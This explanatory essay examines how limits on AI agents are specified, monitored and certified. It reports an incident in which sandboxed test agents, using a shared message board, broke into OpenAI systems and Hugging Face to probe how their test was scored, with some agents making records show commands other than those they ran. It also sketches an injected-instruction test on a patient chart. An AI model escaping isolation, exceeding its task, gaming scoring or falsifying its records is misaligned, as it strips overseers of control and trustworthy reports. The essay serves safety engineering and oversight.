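| A safety report on the agent as well as its model | Published for 4 |
| Safeguards against harmful actions | None documented for 9 |
| A way for users to pause or stop the agent | Documented for 20 |

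The index uses "None found" when there is no public information and "None" only for confirmed absence, so a developer with a "None found" entry may still have done testing. Outsiders may have tested as few as 3 of the 30 agents, or at least 26 if they tested all 23 in the second row without public disclosure. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 made substantive comments. The search covered only English and Mandarin, so it may have missed some documents.

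A secret test is little better than no test for an owner who must justify relying on an agent, because the owner can't cite results that only the developer has seen. The owner can ask the developer for the results, since the lack of publication doesn't show whether the agent is safe.

Disclosure varies in quality too. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, named the firm that had tested its system for security weaknesses but gave no method or results. Other developers publish tests of the language model alone, which do not cover what happens once the model has tools, stored information and permission to act. The developer of an agent often does not control all of those parts.

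### The break-in at Hugging Face

Some failures to keep agents within their limits become public in much more detail. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code as proof. Some of the agents instead broke into OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days of work at OpenAI by three outside researchers.

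OpenAI relied on isolation to limit the agents. It ran them in sandboxes, which are virtual computers cut off from other systems, so that they would have no contact with the internet or with each other. About 1,200 agents nevertheless found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. Many already had the code they needed, but their written reasoning indicates that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

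OpenAI had specified isolation mainly through the sandboxes' configuration, which it had tested. But the sandboxes needed access to an internal service for installing software, and that service had undiscovered flaws. Once the agents got past the technical barrier, the only protection left was their own restraint. Some wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway, while others refused. In terms of Kafalı and colleagues' distinction between mechanisms and norms, the mechanism had failed and only some agents complied with the norm.

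The test also contained a specification fault. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR found that some of these were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now trains its models to report a broken task or stop safely, which the test should have allowed.

Monitoring was weakest where OpenAI had assumed that isolation would hold. The company had programs that check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It also left off safeguards that it uses in its products. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. When the agents' activity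 caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing without understanding the wider problem. It began to uncover the full activity on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring methods for the investigation. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran, though only on a small scale. A monitor that relies on such a record can report that an agent followed a rule when it actually broke it.

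OpenAI's first changes included stronger isolation and compulsory monitoring of written reasoning when its more capable models use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because their response has a deadline, a trace can show if they miss it.

Despite the changes, an agent again reached the internet from a training sandbox in September and ran for two and a half hours, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. OpenAI has since stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists safeguards that include sandboxes during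 research and close monitoring of models in internal use.

According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time before the decision, which accounted for almost all of the delay in July.

### Waymo's freeway restriction

The same questions apply to driverless taxis. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's taxis from the state's freeways, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that three cars had entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get around a police patrol that was holding back traffic.

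The limit in this case, that the cars would stay out of closed lanes and obey the police, was part of the ordinary rules of the road before anyone applied it to software. The problem was also known, because Waymo cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May, and restrictions and corrective measures had followed. The November failures therefore breached a specified limit that the company had already tried to enforce.

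As with the aircraft that had to turn right, a correct rule does not help if the car does not recognise the closure. A monitor that uses the same sensors could miss the same barriers. Outside supervision is more independent, and it played a part here. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of the car at the police stop, and the regulator cited that incident as a contributing reason for its order.

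The regulator responded by banning the cars from freeways until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. They could still drive on city streets. Although the order covered only California, Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

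Neither company's first correction was enough. Closing the route that led to one breach does not show that the limit now holds, so the correction also needs to be verified.

### A good average and a kept boundary

The ban came despite a good overall safety record. Waymo's published analyses have found far fewer injury crashes per mile for its cars than for human drivers. The size of the difference depends on which human drivers the cars are compared with.

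Even if these analyses are correct, they can't establish that the cars stay out of construction zones. A car that drives through a closure without hurting anyone adds miles but no injury crashes, so it very slightly lowers the rate of injury crashes per mile.

A serious local danger can also have little effect on such a large average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs past an active closure, and that on those miles the cars cause injury crashes at 100 times the human average for all miles. If their rate on all other miles is 80% below the human average, the overall rate, as a multiple of that average, is:

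0.9999 × 0.20 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.21

The cars would still have 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. These numbers are invented, but they show why a road worker could reasonably object to the cars while a typical passenger is safer in one.

The breaches do not show that the average is wrong either. Waymo's cars may well prevent many injuries overall, and a freeway ban could increase injuries if passengers switch to more dangerous human drivers. A regulator can use the average to estimate the total harm from allowing or forbidding a service. The boundary protects particular people from a particular danger, and one trace of a car inside a closure is enough to show a violation. A regulator can act on both by restricting the cars only where they have breached the boundary, as California did.

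### Why incidents do not give failure rates

An incident proves that a failure is possible, as the deadlock on the Remote Agent did after thousands of clean runs on Earth. To estimate how often the failure happens, investigators also need to know how many times it could have happened. For Waymo, that is the number of active closures its cars approached, including those they avoided correctly. Three cars entering closures would be a failure rate of 10% if there were 30 approaches, but 0.01% if there were 30,000. Total miles are not a substitute, because most miles contain no closure.

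People must also agree on what to count. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026) quotes the regulator describing "recurring incursions" into construction zones and Waymo referring to "recent freeway construction zone encounters". An encounter could include a car that stopped safely at the barrier.

METR's counts have similar limits. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board could be 6% of the total if there were 20,000 agents, or 1.3% if there were 90,000. Dividing the 700 attackers by those 1,200 would give an even more misleading rate, because METR counted only agents that had already joined the board. METR also relied largely on AI agents, which it described as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and its data were missing a small part of the activity.

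The agents' failures were not independent. After a few agents set up the board, others found it and copied what they read, so 700 agents joining one attack is closer to one large failure than to 700 separate ones. The same may be true of three Waymo cars that run the same software and meet the same barriers. The 3/n bound for a clean test record assumes independent trials, so it does not apply to agents that influence one another.

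Even an accurate rate for the July tests would not apply to OpenAI's products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. The July tests had combined weaker safeguards, unusually persistent agents and tasks that some of the agents could not solve.

The number of publicly known incidents also depends on how closely agents and their targets are watched. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. An attack on a less watchful company might have remained unknown for longer. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents they studied, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, which are among the best documented. An obscure agent with no reported incidents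 may simply have received less scrutiny.

Better investigations would mainly help identify the causes of incidents. After the break-in, METR called for investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the planned remedies address the causes, according to The Decoder. Measuring how often incidents occur also requires routine records of ordinary operation. Waymo would need to record every closure its cars approach, and the owner of a language-model agent every attempt to cross a limit, whether or not a monitor blocked it, and the situations in which the agent could have tried but did not.

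## Requirements, autonomy levels and certification in engineering practice

OpenAI and Waymo both tightened the limits on their systems after something went wrong. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) want development teams to settle such limits before they build an agent. They place this work in requirements engineering, which establishes what software has to do. They argue that teams currently bury these decisions in prompts, tool definitions and runtime policies.

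The missing specification, called the delegated-autonomy boundary, covers what people may delegate to the system, with how much authority and oversight, and how control returns to a human. Two documents are proposed for it. The Agency Justification Record explains why the team needs an agent at all, and the Agentic Delegation Policy sets the terms of delegation.

### Whether to build an agent

The justification record guards against giving autonomy to a component that has no use for it, one of the two mistakes that Nickles and colleagues described in 2002. A task is a good candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria. Arora and colleagues apply them to a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge and to one that comments on programmers' code:

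| Criterion | Hospital discharge | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fix the steps in advance | Yes, there are many exceptions | No, the checks are mostly known |
| The work depends on unstructured information | Yes, such as clinical notes and insurers' letters | No, the rules are explicit |
| The task involves acting on other systems | Yes, patient records and insurers' systems | No, it only reads the code |
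| People can check progress | Yes | Yes |
| People can limit the harm | Yes, a clinician must sign off | Yes, a developer checks each comment |
| The agent should beat a simpler solution by a margin set in advance | Yes, by cutting delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patients | No, the expected gain is too small |

The hospital gets its agent, while the programmers get a language model that performs one fixed step in an ordinary program. The record includes the reasons for both decisions.

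The last "yes" for the hospital is only a commitment, because nobody can measure the advantage before the agent exists. Setting the margin early stops the team from choosing one later that favors the agent, but 90 patients may be too few. Suppose medication errors now affect 10% of discharges, or 9 patients in 90, and the agent passes if 7 or fewer patients are affected. An agent that had no effect on the error rate would pass about 31% of the time by luck, and one that lowered the underlying rate by a fifth would fail about 43% of the time.

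The record must also list conditions that rule out an agent no matter how many criteria the task meets, such as irreversible or high-stakes actions. Sending a patient home is high-stakes, so the hospital system qualifies only because a clinician makes the final decision. If someone later let the agent sign discharge orders, the justification for using an agent would also no longer hold.

### The delegation policy

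In the hospital example, a coordinating agent divides the work among three others. One compares medication records, another deals with insurers and appointments, and the third drafts instructions for the patient. The delegation policy for them has six parts:

| Part | What the team must decide | Example from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The goal, what counts as success and when to stop | Stop if chart data are still missing after two hours |
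| Authority | What the agent may do, and with how much oversight | Never sign a discharge order |
| Information and memory | Which sources to trust and what to keep | Delete the patient's details when the episode of care ends |
| Coordination | When to ask, hand over or escalate | Refer conflicts between agents to a clinician |
| Assurance | Which checks, logs and attack tests to run | Log every access to patient data |
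| Evolution | What to re-test after a change | Repeat the boundary tests after a model upgrade |

The agent's authority has three tiers. In the autonomous tier, the agent acts without review, for example when it reads a chart or compares medication lists. In the advisory tier, it makes a proposal and a human decides, for example when it drafts discharge instructions for a clinician. The prohibited tier contains actions the agent may never take, even if someone tells it to. In this case, they are signing discharge orders, sending instructions to the patient and changing standing medication orders.

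Even in this short example, no tier mentions requesting an insurer's authorisation or booking an appointment, although one agent deals with insurers' portals and outpatient booking systems. The prohibited tier also covers anything outside the delegated domain, so one programmer might block bookings and another might allow them without review. A program could find such gaps by comparing the tiers with the agent's list of tools, much as NOMOS compares its rules with the tools they govern.

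### One ban from requirement to re-test

Arora and colleagues state the ban on signing discharge orders as a requirement, with two attack scenarios and a duty to re-test. They leave open a notation for such policies, a general method for implementing them in software, and an automatic way to derive the rule for deciding whether a test has passed.

In linear temporal logic, the ban could be:

`G ¬agent_signs_order`

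This is a safety property, but someone still has to define "agent signs". If the agent works through a clinician's open session, the hospital's records will show the clinician's signature. A formula that avoids this problem is:

`G(order_signed → clinician_confirmed)`

Every signature now needs a clinician's confirmation, whoever appears to have made it. But this version lets the agent sign once a clinician agrees, which the original ban forbids, so the hospital probably wants both formulas.

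A monitor then has to recognise the events in the formulas. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 355 papers, describes a monitor by Alamdari and colleagues that could do this. A function labels each observed event, for example as "authorisation granted", and the monitor uses the labels to update its verdict on the formula. If the function mislabels a signature, the monitor will miss the violation.

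A simpler safeguard is to give the agent no signing tool. Arora and colleagues point out that existing agent software can enforce lists of permitted tools. But a general tool for updating records might also let the agent change an order's status to "signed". The record system should therefore reject signatures from the agents' accounts, as Ponder's guarded targets would.

Arora and colleagues suggest tests that hide malicious instructions in discharge notes and chain tools to gain extra privileges. A tester could add a note to a fictitious patient's chart saying that the consultant has approved the discharge and wants the system to sign. The agent passes if no signature appears without a clinician's action. The tester should also count blocked attempts, because the policy treats a discharge as successful only after a clinician has signed off, and an agent that pursues success may therefore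 try to sign without permission.

After a model upgrade, the team must repeat the tests at every boundary between tiers and for every escalation rule, and a clinician must approve the result. The upgrade may change how often the agent tries to sign and whether it still escalates when it should, but a block inside the record system works as well with the new model as with the old one. An update to the record system, however, could give the same agent a new way to sign. The general policy covers changes to tools as well as models, but the hospital example covers only model changes and doesn't specify how many test runs are enough.

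Two senior practitioners, one in healthcare and one in business software, advised on both documents, and their comments shaped the criteria and tiers. This is some evidence that the questions in the documents are sensible. Nobody has yet shown that teams who fill in the documents build safer agents, and Arora and colleagues say their next step is to run trials on real systems.

### Two scales of autonomy

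A detailed policy is hard to compare with another company's, and a scale of levels promises something shorter. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, grades an agent by the role left to its user. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme at the oil company ExxonMobil that grades what the company allows an agent to do:

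| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Allowed autonomy (Zheng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The agent performs a single task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over | The agent advises and people act |
| 3 | Consultant: gives guidance while the agent leads | The agent acts under supervision |
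| 4 | Approver: resolves obstacles and approves consequential actions | People set goals and limits but don't supervise each step |
| 5 | Observer: can only watch or switch the agent off | People set policies and the agent runs the operation |

The same number can mean different things on the two scales. A level 2 agent on the first scale carries out its own share of the work, while one on the second only gives advice.

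Zheng and colleagues also rate an agent's capability from C1 to C5. This rating caps its autonomy level, which runs from A1 to A5, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. Reviewers then lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company should redesign the system instead of deploying it. Zheng and colleagues criticize Feng's scale for offering no procedure to assess an agent's capability or the consequences of its mistakes.

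Two deployed systems are each limited to an autonomy level one below their capability level. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its component agents rate C3, but together they can plan and carry out a whole repair, so the system rates C4. The company allows it A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It rates C3, but the company restricts it to advice (A2) because engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

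These cases show that a large company can use the distinction in its decisions. They don't show that the decisions were right, because Zheng and colleagues don't report error rates or whether different reviewers would choose the same levels. They justify A3 for the data system partly because its repairs are reversible. This reason is doubtful, because they also warn that a bad repair can damage data silently, and nobody will reverse damage they haven't noticed.

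### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate. The developer would submit the agent with an autonomy case, an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The autonomy case takes its form from the safety case, which developers of autonomous vehicles already use under the standard UL 4600. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) compares such a case to an argument in court. The certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and setting, and the developer would have to renew it if any of these changed.

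To determine an agent's level, testers would first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it reached a chosen success rate, it would be level 5. Otherwise, they would repeat the tasks with approvals, then with advice, and so on until it reached that rate. Its level would match the least help it needed.

This procedure can mistake incompetence for restraint. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files without asking. It fails the tasks when it works alone and passes when a user guides it, so it gets a low autonomy level. But nothing would stop it from deleting files unsupervised after deployment. A certificate that sets a ceiling on autonomy needs evidence that the agent waits for the user. Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as an early idea, so there is still time to add such a test.

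### What a level can verify

Autonomy levels describe how people and an agent share control, and testers can check parts of this directly. They can leave a request for approval unanswered to see whether the agent waits, or press the off switch mid-task to see whether it stops. A list of permitted actions doesn't cover either case. For example, an agent permitted to read charts may do so whether or not anyone is at the screen.

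A level also lets a buyer compare agents that have entirely different tools. It can apply to actions that nobody thought to list, if the rule is that every consequential action needs approval. The agent must then recognise which actions are consequential, which Feng and colleagues concede may be difficult.

But neither scale can express the hospital's ban on signing. At Feng's level 4 or at A3, the agent could sign an order without exceeding its level if it asked a clinician for permission and got it. At A2, it could neither sign orders nor book appointments. These levels can make an action wait for a human or forbid all actions, but the hospital wants to forbid one action and allow others.

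An autonomy level may not show that a human approved the agent's actions. A3 permits unapproved actions if they are reversible or if the company has another way to limit the damage. In Feng's scheme, an agent's user may be another agent, so software could be giving the approvals. With a list, one entry in the trace can show that the agent did something forbidden, but to check a level, an investigator also needs to know who had the option to intervene and whether they could actually have done so.

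The list matters more for the hospital. The three tiers in the delegation policy already attach a degree of oversight to each action, which provides much of the benefit of levels without giving the whole agent a single grade. A level is still a useful summary for managers who have to compare dozens of agents, as long as nobody treats it as the specification.

### Certification in three layers

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) divides an autonomous system into parts by the kind of decision each part makes, because each kind needs different evidence.

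The reactions layer handles fast, low-level control, such as an autopilot that keeps an aircraft on course. Engineers can analyse it with control mathematics, theorem provers, simulation and tests. Model checking is harder to apply because physical quantities vary continuously, so engineers must use specialised methods or a coarse approximation.

In the rules layer, the system follows explicit rules for normal situations, such as the rules of the air. Model checking and monitors suit this layer. Fisher and colleagues considered existing techniques and regulations sufficient for the first two layers in cars. That now looks optimistic, given how often Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones.

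The principles layer handles situations that the rules don't cover or in which the system should break them. For example, if a drone is about to crash and can avoid a populated area only by crossing a virtual fence around an empty one, it should warn air traffic control and cross the fence. Researchers have model-checked BDI agents that make such choices, but Fisher and colleagues knew of no proposals for testing this layer.

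Some systems barely need the third layer. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch itself off when something unusual happens, and an automated trading system acts too fast to reason about principles.

The hospital's ban belongs to the rules layer and, as worded, allows no exceptions. This is reasonable because the agent can wait for a clinician, and a late discharge usually does less harm than a wrong one. Absolute bans therefore suit actions that can safely be left undone, but are less suitable for a falling drone, which cannot wait. The law may also limit the exceptions designers can allow. According to Fisher and colleagues, German law at the time did not let drivers break the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation.

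### What regulators would have to supply

Regulators write most of their rules for people and take human common sense for granted. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the way authorities license the people who now do the job, then asking four questions:

- What does the licence test, and how could anyone test it in software? A written exam shows little about a program that can memorise the answers, so examiners would need scenarios in which it has to apply the knowledge.
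- Which abilities does the licence take for granted? A pilot would notice that a wing had come off, and knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts.
- Which laws apply, and when is it acceptable to break them?
- What do the controls assume about their user, such as human hands or human reaction times?

Regulators would also have to specify how much work the system must do. Without a minimum level of traffic, an air traffic control system could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft, much like the orange seller that refuses every offer.

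The second question is probably the most useful one for the hospital. A nurse would notice that a patient who is due to go home cannot stand up, even if no checklist mentions it. An agent that reads only the chart would miss this unless somebody had recorded it.

Fisher and colleagues use the layers to describe seven kinds of system, from vacuum cleaners to driverless trains and home assistants. The examples show that the layers can describe very different machines, but they do not test certification. Fisher and colleagues did not expect such systems to be certified at the time.

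### What has happened in standards since

*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) explains that standards are voluntary, but regulators, whose rules are mandatory, rely on them when they need criteria for certifying a system. Progress in standards is therefore a reasonable sign of how close certification is.

Several drafts on Fisher's list have become standards of IEEE, an international engineering association, and two of them are directly relevant to certification. IEEE 7001, published in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022), defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. IEEE 7009, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, followed in July 2024 (IEEE, 2024). According to its abstract, it includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale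 from weak to strong. IEEE approved a follow-on project, P7009.1, in November 2024.

IEEE had authorised both projects by 2017, so the certification framework did not start either standard. The framework is connected to the fail-safe standard through Michael Fisher, who helped write *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) while that standard was still in development.

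P2817, a guide to verifying autonomous systems, is closer to the framework's purpose. IEEE describes it as a way for users to design a verification process that suits their system and resources. *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) described the guide as "approaching completion" in June 2026, after six years of work. IEEE SA's *NesCom recommendations* (2025) had already proposed extending its deadline to the end of 2026. A joint draft from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC covers the verification and validation of AI systems, including formal methods. It went back to committee in October 2025.

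None of this yet lets an owner obtain a certificate that an agent can recognise the limits of its authority. *ARC* (2026) finds that no current IEEE project produces a certifiable assessment of deployed robots' cognitive abilities, such as recognising when to decline to act. This gap helps the paper's case for its own governance scheme, but the state of the IEEE projects supports the finding. Participants in a workshop described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) also expected regulators to need significant time to catch up.

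### What surveys of practice show

Certification is uncommon even among professional developers of autonomous systems. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) reports that 24% of 41 respondents, or about ten, said their system had gone through certification. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 39%. The standards they named included internal ones as well as NASA's standards and a security guide, so some of the ten would not count under Fisher and colleagues' definition, which requires certification by an independent body.

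Of the 36 developers who answered a question about verification and validation, 83% had checked their software's performance and 78% had checked its correctness. About eight did not report checking correctness.

Fisher and colleagues suggest, from experience rather than a survey, why more engineers don't use formal methods. Theorem proving takes the most training, and companies struggle to find qualified staff. For model checking, they consider building the model and specifying the requirement the biggest bottlenecks. AI has since made proofs much easier to write, which helps with the shortage of experts. It helps less with requirements, because people still have to agree on what they want.

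Requirements also get the least attention in research on language-model agents. Ge and colleagues sorted their 355 papers by stage of development, counting a paper more than once if it contributed to several stages:

| Stage | Papers | Share of the 355 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and assurance | 215 | 61% |
| Architecture and design | 127 | 36% |
| Implementation and integration | 76 | 21% |
| Maintenance and evolution | 49 | 14% |
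| Requirements | 26 | 7% |

The main analysis left out 1,043 eligible preprints with no evidence of formal publication, so the shares for all research may differ. The gap between testing and requirements is large enough that it would probably remain if they were included. This gap matters because a test can only check an agent against requirements that somebody has written.

Some of the 26 papers address steps that Arora and colleagues leave open. Doshi and colleagues first identify the people an agent could affect and what they could lose, then derive rules for the agent's tools. For a calendar agent, privacy concerns lead to a limit on what it may put in an email. This method could reveal the need for a restriction that nobody had thought of, but its evaluation is preliminary. Another system checks that a request to pay a bonus names the employee, the amount and the justification before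 the agent can act on it. Its experiments show how well such conditions work once someone has chosen them.

The specifications that developers write often lack detail. Wen examined 878 sets of instructions for cybersecurity agents and found signs of a worked example in only 19% of them. In six that Wen studied more closely, the instructions lacked some of the details needed to write even a first test. Those details had to come from the accompanying code, so a test based on them largely checks the code against itself.

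Maintaining the instructions is also a problem. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described revising their agents' instructions and lists of prohibited actions as they worked. Ge and colleagues class these accounts as observations of practice rather than a tested procedure for managing changes. They consider how developers should agree on a revision, choose between conflicting requests, and check that the new version preserves the behavior people had accepted to be unresolved questions.
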